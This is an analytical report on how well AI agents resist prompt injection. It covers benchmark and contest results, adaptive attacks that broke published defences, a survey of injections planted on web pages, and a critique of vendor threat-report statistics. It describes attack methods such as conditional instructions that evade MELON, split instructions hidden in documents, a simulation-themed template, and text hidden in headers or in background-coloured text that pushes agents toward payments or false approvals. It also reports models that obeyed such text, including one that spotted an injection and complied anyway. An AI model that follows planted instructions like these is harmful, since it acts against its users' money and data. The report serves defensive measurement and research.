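These rates are all correct, but someone choosing a model could conclude that Opus 4.5 is almost immune to prompt injection or easy to break, depending on which rate they read.

The number of attempts explains much of the difference. But the 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts at 1% each assumes that every task is equally vulnerable. If a benchmark has *m* tasks and an attempt on task *i* succeeds with probability *pᵢ*, the expected share of tasks broken within *n* independent attempts is

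(1/*m*) Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ].

The average success rate of a single attack attempt doesn't show which of two agents is safer against a persistent attacker. Suppose that rate is 1% for both agents. If one agent has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the task, 100 attempts per task would succeed at least once on about 63% of tasks. If the other always fails on one task in 100 and never on the rest, 100 attempts per task would still succeed on only 1% of tasks.

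If every attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in 10 attempts and 99% of the time in 100. The measured rates were lower, at 33.6% and 63%, probably because some tasks were much harder to attack than others. Extrapolating from the single-attempt rate would therefore have overstated the risk, although an attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than one whose attempts are independent.

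### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A fixed attack uses text written in advance. An adaptive attacker may know how the defence works, or may try an attack, observe what the agent does and revise the text. *PIPETTE* treats these as separate abilities, and a strong attacker has both.

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Ten were against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most had originally reported success rates near zero. The researchers' attacks all followed the same cycle of proposing some text, scoring the result, keeping the most promising attempts and revising them. They ran this cycle in four ways:

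- Gradient search uses a model's internal calculations to work out which tokens to change. The researchers used it against only one defence and consider it unreliable.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for text that gets closer to the goal.
- Evolutionary search has a language model rewrite earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- Human testing took the form of an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

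The table shows the results of the evolutionary search on 80 AgentDojo task pairs. The ordinary-task and fixed-attack columns are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | How it works | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from outside text | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
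| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the adaptive attack succeeded against the undefended model on 75% of the task pairs. Testing with only the fixed attack would have made the model look safe.

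The paper's main result is a success rate above 90% against most of the defences. That figure describes the weaker models better than GPT-5 Mini, where the rates with a defence ranged from 47% to 81%. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these rates too, which is plausible but untested. Results also varied a lot between runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

#### Filters

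PIGuard resisted the search best, but Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. PromptGuard had little effect on either ordinary work or the attacks. Many successful injections looked like routine office procedures, such as a policy requiring the agent to log a request before answering. A filter strict enough to catch these would also flag a lot of legitimate email.

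The MELON defence replaces the user's request with a neutral one and checks which tool calls the agent still makes. If the agent still sends an email, for example, the instruction probably came from the outside text. Attackers who knew this wrote conditional instructions that applied only when the agent was working on the user's real task. Against Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it.

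Filters still help somewhat against attackers who make little effort. In Anthropic's browser tests, where an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, improved safeguards reduced the success rate of individual attacks from 13.8% to 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic measured its own product, and this is a rate per attack, so it can't be compared directly with the table above.

Papers on newer defences continue to report no successful attacks. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that pauses the agent after each tool result and replays its next step with a cleaned version of the outside content. If the proposed action depends on what was removed, the system revises the action and lets the agent continue. No attacks succeeded on AgentDojo across three models and three kinds of attack, and the agents completed 76% of user tasks while under attack.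 That completion rate is encouraging, because many defences simply stop the agent. But several defences in Nasr and colleagues' study had also reported almost no successful attacks, so outside researchers still need to confirm AgentSentry's result by trying to break it.

#### Trained resistance

Training a model to ignore injections did no better against adaptive attacks. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had preference training like SecAlign's. Nasr and colleagues raised this to 96% with an evolutionary search. Against StruQ, their reinforcement learning attack succeeded in every case they tried, often by writing text that imitated system instructions.

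These are research models, and the result doesn't show that all training fails. Undefended GPT-5 Mini resisted the search better than Meta SecAlign did.

#### People and automated attacks

People and the evolutionary search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in each. This comparison favours the people because it treats hundreds of contestants as one attacker. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search.

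In the contest, attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3% of the time without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% with it. The filter probably didn't make the model easier to hijack. The figures come from one task pair, and contestants may have reused attacks they had developed elsewhere.

### A public competition

In the largest of these tests, 464 people attacked 13 models on Gray Swan's platform. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers included staff from several of the companies whose models were tested and from British and American government institutes, but contestants didn't know which model they were attacking.

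Each scenario started partway through a conversation, and the contestant filled in one piece of outside content. In one email scenario, the contestant had to make the agent mark an urgent message about a contract as read and leave it out of the summary. Contestants usually had to make the agent both take the harmful action and hide it in its final answer.

The headline rates are lower because an attack counts as successful only if the agent also conceals it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those attempts also passed the check on its answer. Sending a company's data to a stranger harms the company whether or not the agent mentions it.

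Success also depended on the kind of agent. Attacks worked 4.8% of the time on agents using tools such as email, 3.1% on agents operating a computer screen and 2.5% on coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception to the overall pattern: attacks on it worked 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer screen. Coding agents had the lowest rate but still aren't safe, since one successful attack can expose a project's publishing credentials.

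Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. A real attacker would usually know less. But the rates average over beginners and failed experiments, so an expert with the same information could succeed more often. Successes also kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas.

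One attack template that told the model it was inside a simulation with its own control panel succeeded, with small changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44–81% of the time, but attacks that had succeeded against the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. An attacker can therefore develop an attack against a well-defended model and expect it to work on many others.

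### The newest figures

The next table gives results for more recent models. The company figures come from VentureBeat and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, except for TechFeed's.

| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Success rate | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, tools and computer use | 1; 15 | 0.2%; 2.0% | Anthropic |
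| Claude Opus 4.8 | Same test | 1; 15 | 0.5%; 5.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | 7.03%; 2.09% with safeguards | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks on agents | Rate per attempt | 3.77% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks by an automated attacker | Rate per attempt | About 0.05% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Replay of attacks from the public competition | 1 | 16% | Dziemian and colleagues |
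| Seven models, average | Email, GitHub and Slack | Repeated revision | 61.4% | Lee and colleagues |

The rows don't form a ranking, because each team used different tasks and attacks. For example, Anthropic's own measurements for Opus 4.8 put the success rate of a single attempt at 0.5% in one test and 7.03% in another. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) draws on a study of 14 models to propose an adaptive method that isolates one variable at a time.

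Against GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks hidden in content that an agent reads (indirect injection) succeeded roughly 75 times as often as attacks typed by the user (direct injection), so a test of direct injection can't replace a test of indirect injection. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.32% of the time against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, OpenAI's two smaller versions.

Prompt injection succeeded against Opus 5 in none of 129 browser-agent test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. VentureBeat's headline had put the browser success rate against Opus 4.8 at 31% before safeguards. The Decoder says Opus 5 is nearly immune when used in Anthropic's own software, so part of the improvement may come from the surrounding safeguards.

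If a system resists attack in all 129 independent test scenarios, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This limit also assumes that the scenarios resemble what real attackers will try.

OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Like any jailbreak result, this is weak evidence about indirect injection.

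### Whether training on more attacks helps

Developers often use an automated attacker to collect successful injections, then train the agent to resist them. In November 2026, *PIPETTE* reported that training on a larger collection can produce a weaker agent.

The researchers ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against two small open models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained separate copies of each model on each program's successful injections, using two training methods, and tested the copies against three kinds of attack that weren't in the training data. The table gives the result for whichever attack worked best.

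| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of good answers | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation of good answers | 15.0% | 20.0% |

The larger collection did worse in three of the four comparisons, but there were only 40 test tasks. The first row shows 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The other rows differ by one or two tasks, which could easily be chance.

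According to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against untrained Qwen3-4B. Training on either collection therefore made that model safer on these tasks, and the smaller collection helped more. The experiment didn't compare large and small collections from the same program, so something other than size could explain the difference.

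The researchers attribute this to the attack programs reusing a few tricks. Once a program learns that it can redirect an agent by claiming the user's task is finished, it earns more rewards by rewording that claim than by looking for a new trick. To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model break each attack into its strategies, then measured how well those strategies explained attacks from another source. For both programs, this score stopped improving early, even as the programs collected more successful attacks. The result supports the explanation, though the measurement depends on a language model's judgement.

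*PIPETTE* gives its attack program an extra reward for successful attacks that use a new strategy. After training on its collection of attacks, agents resisted nearly all fixed attacks, but attackers who could revise their text over about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks.

Training can also make an agent less useful. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama 3.1 8B completed 15% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%, so some of its apparent resistance may have come from doing less. *PIPETTE*'s method avoided this on Qwen3-4B, which completed 62% of ordinary tasks before training and 65% after. These results are all from small models, and a leading developer with more varied data might get different ones.

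### Whether models have improved

The best evidence of improvement comes from giving old and new models the same test. With 15 attempts, attackers' success rate fell from 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 improved more in injection resistance than in any other area of the company's agent safety tests. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

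Some of this improvement may be specific to the tests. The replayed attacks included ones that contestants developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none developed against Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition. The organisers also give each company the attacks that worked on its own models, and a company can train on them. Anthropic helped develop the benchmark of 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios on which Opus 5 scored 2.0%. Anthropic is at least moving to harder tests, since this benchmark replaced an older one that Claude models had nearly mastered.

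General ability explains little of the difference in how well models resist injection, and the developer's training methods seem to matter more. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between a model's score on difficult science questions and its resistance to injection. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

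Adaptive attacks are improving too. Lee and colleagues split the attacker's instruction into two incomplete pieces, hid them in a long document and added a cue telling the agent to combine them. A program revised the pieces after each failure. The attack succeeded 61.4% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for a similar search that kept the instruction whole, and it did better on all seven models. An agent that has learned to recognise complete commands may miss one that it has to assemble.

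Lee and colleagues could run each agent repeatedly and watch its tool calls. An outsider attacking the company assistant would probably have to build a copy of it first, and the real assistant might have extra safeguards. The study shows that attacks on these models can still succeed under favourable conditions, but not how often an attack emailed by a stranger would succeed.

Models have therefore improved against known attacks and single attempts, but the evidence for improvement against a determined attacker is much weaker. Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times in 2026 with new scenarios, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Gray Swan has also organised a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on production agents, which should better show how models and their safeguards perform together.

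## What prompt injections have been found on the open web?

Most of the prompt injections that researchers have found on public web pages come from the sites' own operators, who want to disrupt, deter or detect AI systems. A few are meant to steal data or money. None of the main published surveys confirms that any of these injections worked against a real user's agent.

These surveys examine what an agent is likely to meet when it opens an ordinary page, while tests such as Gray Swan's competition show what skilled attackers can do to a model.

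### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

The largest count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

The researchers searched for fixed phrases because running an AI detector over that much text would have cost too much. They collected known examples, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, from research papers and incident reports, then swapped in alternative words to produce 3,963 phrases. An algorithm searched each page for all of them in a single pass.

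The search produced 27,860 matches. Many were tutorials or articles about prompt injection, so the researchers grouped matches with similar surroundings and checked whether each text was giving a machine an instruction or only quoting one. They confirmed 12,075 injections, or 43% of the matches, on 9,676 pages. The share of pages affected was therefore

9,676 / 1,200 million ≈ 8 per million.

An agent that opened these addresses at random would reach a page with an injection about once in 124,000 pages.

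The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected machines, which raised the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The extra cases can't show how common injections are, because the researchers searched the two services only for pages that matched their phrases.

Adding these services also raised the number of hosts from 285 to 2,042, but each host can't be counted as a separate author, because a single template, an instruction to repeat a fixed piece of text indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 hosts. Page counts can mislead too. Another template, a request for a story, appeared on 1,463 pages belonging to only two hosts.

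#### What a phrase search misses

A phrase search finds only injections that use the expected words. Neither the EchoLeak email nor the issue title in the Cline attack relied on telling the model to ignore its instructions, so the search could easily have missed similar text on a web page.

The search could also miss injections in encoded text, in languages other than English or in images. A site can also detect an AI agent and show the injection only to it, while Common Crawl receives a harmless page. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound.

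The search method also affects how similar the injections appear. The researchers report that 99% try to override the model's task directly and that 54 templates account for 95% of cases. But orders to override earlier instructions were among their main search targets, so a high share of direct overrides was likely. A filter based on those templates would catch most of the injections they found, but it might catch few of the ones their search missed.

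### What the injections ask for

The table covers all 15,387 injections. Some have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers or endless text |
| Content protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | Don't train on this page or reuse personal details |
| Bot detection | 3,096 | 245 | Include a telltale phrase in the reply |
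| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Promotion | 1,521 | 139 | Recommend this product or cite this page |
| Data theft | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or secret keys |

Nine of the 13 data theft attempts targeted the system prompt, and four targeted secrets such as keys. The disruption row includes another 157 injections with commands such as deleting files or database tables.

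Some of the smaller categories come largely from one site. The researchers found 542 injections demanding that AI systems cite a page as a source, and all but one appear to come from a single host.

### Why site owners write them

Site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl data. Another 17.6% were in material that sites publish for others, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in users' comments and posts.

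Many website operators want to keep AI companies from collecting their work. They usually use a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers what they may read, but a crawler can ignore it. They can also block individual crawlers. Go Make Things' *poisoning the ai well* calls this untenable in the long term because some crawlers don't identify themselves and new ones keep appearing.

Some site owners have turned to prompt injection instead. In *consent llm scrapers and poisoning the well*, Bailey proposed ending each blog post with an instruction to print "cabbage" 100,000 times, hoping to waste the scraper's money and perhaps crash its model. Bailey wanted to hide the text from sighted readers and people using screen readers. Go Make Things adopted the idea and put hidden text on every page of its site.

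Khodayari and colleagues cite a near-identical text, with five million repetitions, as an example of disruption, which they class as offensive. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also lists Bailey's site in a report on web attacks. Yet Bailey describes the text as protection, so a count of "offensive" injections can include many that their authors consider defensive.

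The method offers limited protection. A crawler that only saves pages for later training doesn't run a model on them at that point, so nothing follows the instruction. The text can also affect an ordinary reader who asks an assistant to summarise the post. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that these injections cause friction and disruption more than they control what AI systems do.

Bot detection is a more promising use because it is still useful when some agents ignore the injection. An employer can hide text in a job advertisement that asks applicants to include a particular phrase, and any application containing the phrase probably came from an AI agent. Another 598 injections act as honeypots, for example by asking the agent to contact a server and give its model's name.

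Job applicants use the same trick against employers. The researchers found 48 injections promoting a candidate, including an instruction for the screening system to give the candidate full marks and deduct points from everyone else.

### Where the text is hidden

Just over half of the injections (7,887) were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page but the browser doesn't display. Most used non-standard header names such as "X-AI" and "X-LLM". An operator can easily add headers across a whole site, but the text reaches a model only if the application passes the headers on.

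The other injections were inside the pages and files themselves:

- 1,996 were in structured data, mostly machine-readable descriptions that sites provide for search engines.
- 675 were in comments in the code.
- 221 were in page titles and other metadata.
- 4,608 were in the ordinary HTML elements that make up a page.

In January 2026, the researchers opened the pages in the last group to see whether a person could read the injected text. By then, 1,583 of the injections were gone and 86 were on pages that wouldn't load. Of the rest, 2,703 were hidden and 236 were visible. Common ways of hiding the text included matching it to the background colour, covering it and shrinking it to a pixel or less.

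Some of the "hidden" text may have been readable. The test counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the usual minimum in accessibility guidelines. Pale grey text can fall below that level and still be legible.

About 87% of all the injections were invisible to visitors, counting those in headers and other parts that browsers don't display. Hidden injections aren't necessarily malicious, since Bailey had an innocent reason for hiding the text.

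### Whether models obey them

To find out whether models follow these texts, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different injections at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, and the researchers checked the answers from all 5,200 trials by hand.

| Page format | Followed the injection | Failed to produce a usable answer |
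|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Across all formats, models followed the injection in 81 trials, or 1.6%. Plain text was the riskiest format, probably because converting a page to plain text removes the code showing that a passage is hidden, so the injection looks like part of the article.

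Many of the HTML and raw-response inputs were too long for the model, so Khodayari and colleagues warn that the low rates for these formats don't prove resistance. These overlong inputs explain little of the difference, though, since leaving them out raises the rate only to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses.

The true risk with plain text may be higher than 3.9%. Converting a page to plain text discards its headers and comments, so some of the 100 injections probably never reached the model in that format.

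Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed 8.0% of the injections in plain text. The two closed commercial models, one of which was GPT-5.4, followed only five injections in 800 trials across all formats. They pointed out the injection in about a quarter of their answers. In six trials, however, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

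These rates are far below those in adversarial tests, where attackers revise their text until it works. Most of the web injections are fixed strings that nobody seems to have adapted to a particular model. The trials tested only summarization, without tools, so they don't measure how often an agent would take a harmful action.

Combining the 1.6% rate with the share of affected pages suggests that an agent picking pages at random would follow an injection very roughly once in 8 million pages, and the result would usually be nonsense rather than theft. Real agents don't pick pages at random, though, and an attacker can try to lure agents to a particular site.

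### Google's scan and the 32% rise

In April 2026, Google published its own scan of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions each contain 2–3 billion pages. Google first used software to search for known phrases, then used its Gemini model to assess the text's purpose and whether it seemed out of place, and finally had people review the results.

Google's researchers sorted most of the injections into six categories:

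- Pranks, such as telling an assistant to tweet like a bird.
- Guidance, such as asking AI summaries to include extra context.
- Promotion of a business in AI answers.
- Deterrence. One site tried to lure agents to a page that streams text without end.
- Data theft.
- Destruction, such as commands to delete the user's files.

Google labels only the last two as malicious, and considers them unsophisticated. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes injections that told an AI to collect IP addresses and credentials and email them to the attacker. Google thought that whoever wrote its data-theft example was running an experiment. It found no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that security researchers published in 2025.

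Google's team repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* called this a "sharp uptick". But Google doesn't give the number of cases in either month, so the percentage is hard to interpret.

Increases from 25 cases to 33 and from 10,000 to 13,200 are both 32%. If the cases were independent, chance could easily produce the first increase but would almost never produce the second.

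The number of malicious injections may be fairly small. Khodayari and colleagues found at most 170 injections that attempted data theft or contained harmful commands, the categories closest to Google's malicious ones. A 32% rise from 170 would be about 54 more cases, and all of them could come from one site that repeats an injection on every page.

The archive also varies in size from month to month. If Google compared raw counts, a larger crawl in February could explain some or all of the rise. Growth of 32% every three months would triple the total in a year, but a change over one three-month period can't show whether growth will continue at that pace.

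Khodayari and colleagues' data can't show whether injections are becoming more common either. The researchers looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive and found that 65.8% of the available copies from a year earlier already had an injection, so many injections last a long time. But they started from pages that had an injection in October 2025, so they would have missed any that owners had removed before then. The 34.2% of copies without an injection is therefore not a measure of growth.

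### Pages that ask for money

Some web injections are written to make an agent spend its user's money. In the same week as Google's report, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described ten injections that the security company Forcepoint had found on live sites. One, in a comment in the page's code, gave a PayPal link and steps for sending $5,000. Another, in a page's metadata, directed agents to a donation page run by the payment company Stripe.

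Sewani calls the PayPal text a weaponised attack because its instructions are so specific. The instructions show what their author wanted an agent to do, but not that any agent did it, and Sewani identifies no victim.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, had already described the same PayPal page, so the two reports provide only one example between them. Unit 42's 12 cases also include attempts to make agents buy running shoes, take out a paid subscription and donate money.

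In another case, a scam advertisement for "military glasses" contained hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 found 24 injection attempts on a single page, using different ways to hide or disguise the message. This looks like a real fraudster trying to get past an automated check. In a heading, Unit 42 calls it the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review, but its researchers say they know of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker.

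Unit 42 rates attacks by the attacker's intent, so a hidden line telling an AI to delete its database counts as "critical" even if no agent reading the page could delete one.

Unit 42's percentages also differ greatly from those of Khodayari and colleagues. Data destruction accounts for 14.2% of the intents Unit 42 found, while such commands made up about 1% of Khodayari and colleagues' injections. Visible text was Unit 42's most common delivery method, at 37.8%, but was rare in the academic study. Unit 42 used its own monitoring data, which may cover a different mix of sites, and doesn't say how many cases the percentages represent. The shares of its three most common intents, 28.6%, 14.2% and 9.5%, almost exactly match 6, 3 and 2 cases out of 21, although larger numbers would fit too.

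#### A more organised campaign

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security company Zscaler, provides the best evidence of a planned campaign. It describes a site posing as documentation for a Python package. The pages contained search terms that a developer's agent might use when trying to install the package or fix an error. The site used hidden text and structured data to tell the agent that it needed a $3 licence key and where to pay. It also displayed the payment options to human visitors, so it could defraud them too.

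Zscaler linked the site to ten repositories in one GitHub account, each connected to a similar website. One of these sites was the running-shoe page from Unit 42's report.

Sewani argued that repeated wording across sites suggested organised tools rather than isolated experiments. Bloggers copying each other could explain some of the repetition, as it does for the hidden text on Bailey's and Go Make Things' sites. A single account with ten related repositories is much stronger evidence of organisation.

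To test the payment attack, Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, then ran it with 26 models. Four of them paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No real money was involved. The result shows only that the attack can work in a permissive test, though Zscaler says it demonstrates "measurable real-world impact".

The site also asked for payment in cryptocurrency, so Zscaler checked the attacker's wallet. It had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested. Zscaler suggests that the payments may have come from earlier attacks. The payments don't confirm that an AI agent paid.

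A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained instructions for models to treat its address as the official one. No model accepted the fake site when Zscaler also supplied the real one. When Zscaler supplied only the fake site, GPT-5.4 accepted it in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another.

### What web scans cannot see

Allowing for differences in method, the reports mostly agree that simple injections are easy to find, many serve the site owner's purposes, and a small number are attempts at fraud or damage. Google's description of low sophistication fits most of the archive, though the campaign Zscaler reported is more elaborate than anything Google described.

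None of these scans covers email or private documents, where the company assistant would encounter many of its attacks. EchoLeak, for example, arrived by email, and Microsoft found the recommendation-planting prompts in links sent by email.

Common Crawl also leaves out most social media because it skips pages that require a login. Google says people have observed injections on social media and that it will study them separately. The archive also skips sites that forbid crawling, probably including many whose owners most oppose AI scrapers. The scans may therefore undercount defensive injections as well as attacks.

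Even a complete scan of the web would show only what agents might read. To find victims, researchers would need agents' activity logs or payment records, which are mostly held by AI companies, their customers and payment firms. Apart from Zscaler's check of one wallet, none of these reports uses such records.

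## What do threat reports say about growth, and what do their figures count?

Threat reports give good evidence that attackers are using AI more and increasingly targeting the software, accounts and data around AI systems. The reports don't show how fast prompt injection against deployed systems is growing. The best-known growth figure, an 89% rise reported in CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), covers attacks by groups that use AI, regardless of target.

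### Five kinds of count

Threat reports' figures count five things: attacks by people who use AI, attempts against AI systems, confirmed victims, published flaws, and opinions given in surveys. For example, a criminal who uses a chatbot to write phishing emails adds only to the first count. A researcher who publishes a demonstration of data theft from an office assistant adds to the count of published flaws, though there may be no attacker or victim.

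Opinion surveys are the least direct evidence of attacks. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 87% of respondents named AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk. Most respondents can't observe attacks on other organisations, and some have probably read the vendors' reports. The figure measures respondents' concern, which may or may not be due to an increase in attacks.

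The table includes the base of each figure, meaning the number or group it starts from.

| What it counts | Publisher and period | Figure | Base | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers using AI | CrowdStrike, 2025 against 2024 | 89% more attacks by groups that use AI | No totals given | Sells security software and services |
| Attempts | Google, November 2025 to February 2026 | 32% more malicious injections on web pages | No totals given | Sells AI and security services |
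| Attempts | Microsoft, 60 days, reported February 2026 | 50 planted prompts from 31 companies | No earlier period | Sells AI assistants and security software |
| Victims | CrowdStrike, August 2025 | More than 90 customers running malicious code | One incident, own customers only | Sells security software and services |
| Published flaws | Brodt and colleagues, 2023 to January 2026 | 3, then 12, then 21 cases | 36 cases chosen for prominence | Some cases are a co-author's own work |
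| Opinion | World Economic Forum, 2026 edition | 87% name AI vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing risk | Survey respondents | Funded by member companies |

Selling security services lets CrowdStrike and Google see attacks that outsiders can't. Their commercial interest doesn't make their figures false, but they choose which figures to release and how to describe them.

The table omits two other figures because they remain unconfirmed. One is a 340% rise attributed to the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, and the other is a claim attributed to OWASP that prompt injection affects 73% of deployments. A 340% rise means 4.4 times the earlier level, but like Google's 32% it is hard to interpret without the number of cases. The 73% figure would need a definition of "affects", since a deployment can be vulnerable without anyone having attacked it. It would also need to be reconciled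 with OWASP's review of 7,714 incidents, in which prompt injection was too rare to make the top ten on counts alone.

### The 89% rise

CrowdStrike compares the number of attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 with the number in 2024. Under that wording, an attack can count even if it didn't involve AI, as long as the group behind it uses AI somewhere in its work.

A North Korean group that gets its members hired under false identities used AI to create the identities and to do the coding jobs. Another group used AI to translate a fake web prompt into Ukrainian. Neither use targets an AI system.

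The report's chapter on AI gives neither the number of attacks nor the number of groups it classes as AI-enabled. Without those numbers, readers can't tell why the total rose, which could have several causes. Suppose ten groups used AI in 2024 and made ten attacks each, for a total of 100. If nine more groups took up AI the next year and every group still made ten attacks, the total would rise 90% to 190, even though no group attacked more often.

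CrowdStrike says that most groups that adopted AI increased their attacks, so it may have compared the same groups in both years. That would avoid this problem but leave another, because a group that attacks more often produces more evidence, which gives analysts more chances to find an AI-written script and class the group as AI-enabled.

A few busy groups could also account for much of the rise. The ransomware group PUNK SPIDER, one of the report's examples of AI use, carried out 198 intrusions in 2025, up 134%, which works out to about 113 more than in 2024. CrowdStrike found AI-generated scripts in the group's attacks, including one that extracted passwords from backup software. To show that AI caused the increase, CrowdStrike would need to compare PUNK SPIDER with similar groups that don't use AI.

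Despite its headline number, CrowdStrike's report concludes that AI mostly improves attackers' established techniques and hasn't created new kinds of attack. Its main case study is LAMEHUG, a Russian state group's malware that uses a language model to write its commands. CrowdStrike found that LAMEHUG was not meaningfully more effective or sophisticated than traditional malware.

CrowdStrike (2026) was less cautious in its press release, announcing that "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%", which sounds like a count of attacks that used AI. The release also misstated an unrelated figure. The report found a 42% increase in the number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before public disclosure, but the release states that attackers exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before disclosure.

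### The 90 organisations

The press release also states that adversaries injected malicious prompts into generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations. That number almost certainly comes from a single incident, the Nx compromise of August 2025, so it probably doesn't count companies whose assistants obeyed a hostile email.

In the full report, CrowdStrike says its staff responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running the malicious Nx packages. Those packages prompted the victims' own AI tools to help steal credentials and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike doesn't explicitly connect this passage to the one in its press release, but the number, the method and the stolen goods all match.

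The 90 customers were all running the code, but their AI tools didn't necessarily follow its instructions. Many Nx victims had none of the targeted tools, and Claude refused some of the requests, so the number of organisations where a model helped the thieves may be well below 90. But 90 is far too low as a count of everyone affected by the Nx attack, because it covers only one security company's customers.

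CrowdStrike's two documents also classify the incident differently. The full report discusses it under attackers' use of AI and leaves it out of the part on threats to AI systems. The press release lists it under the heading "AI Is the New Attack Surface".

Whichever category is right, the number says nothing about growth, since it describes one incident and has no earlier figure to compare with.

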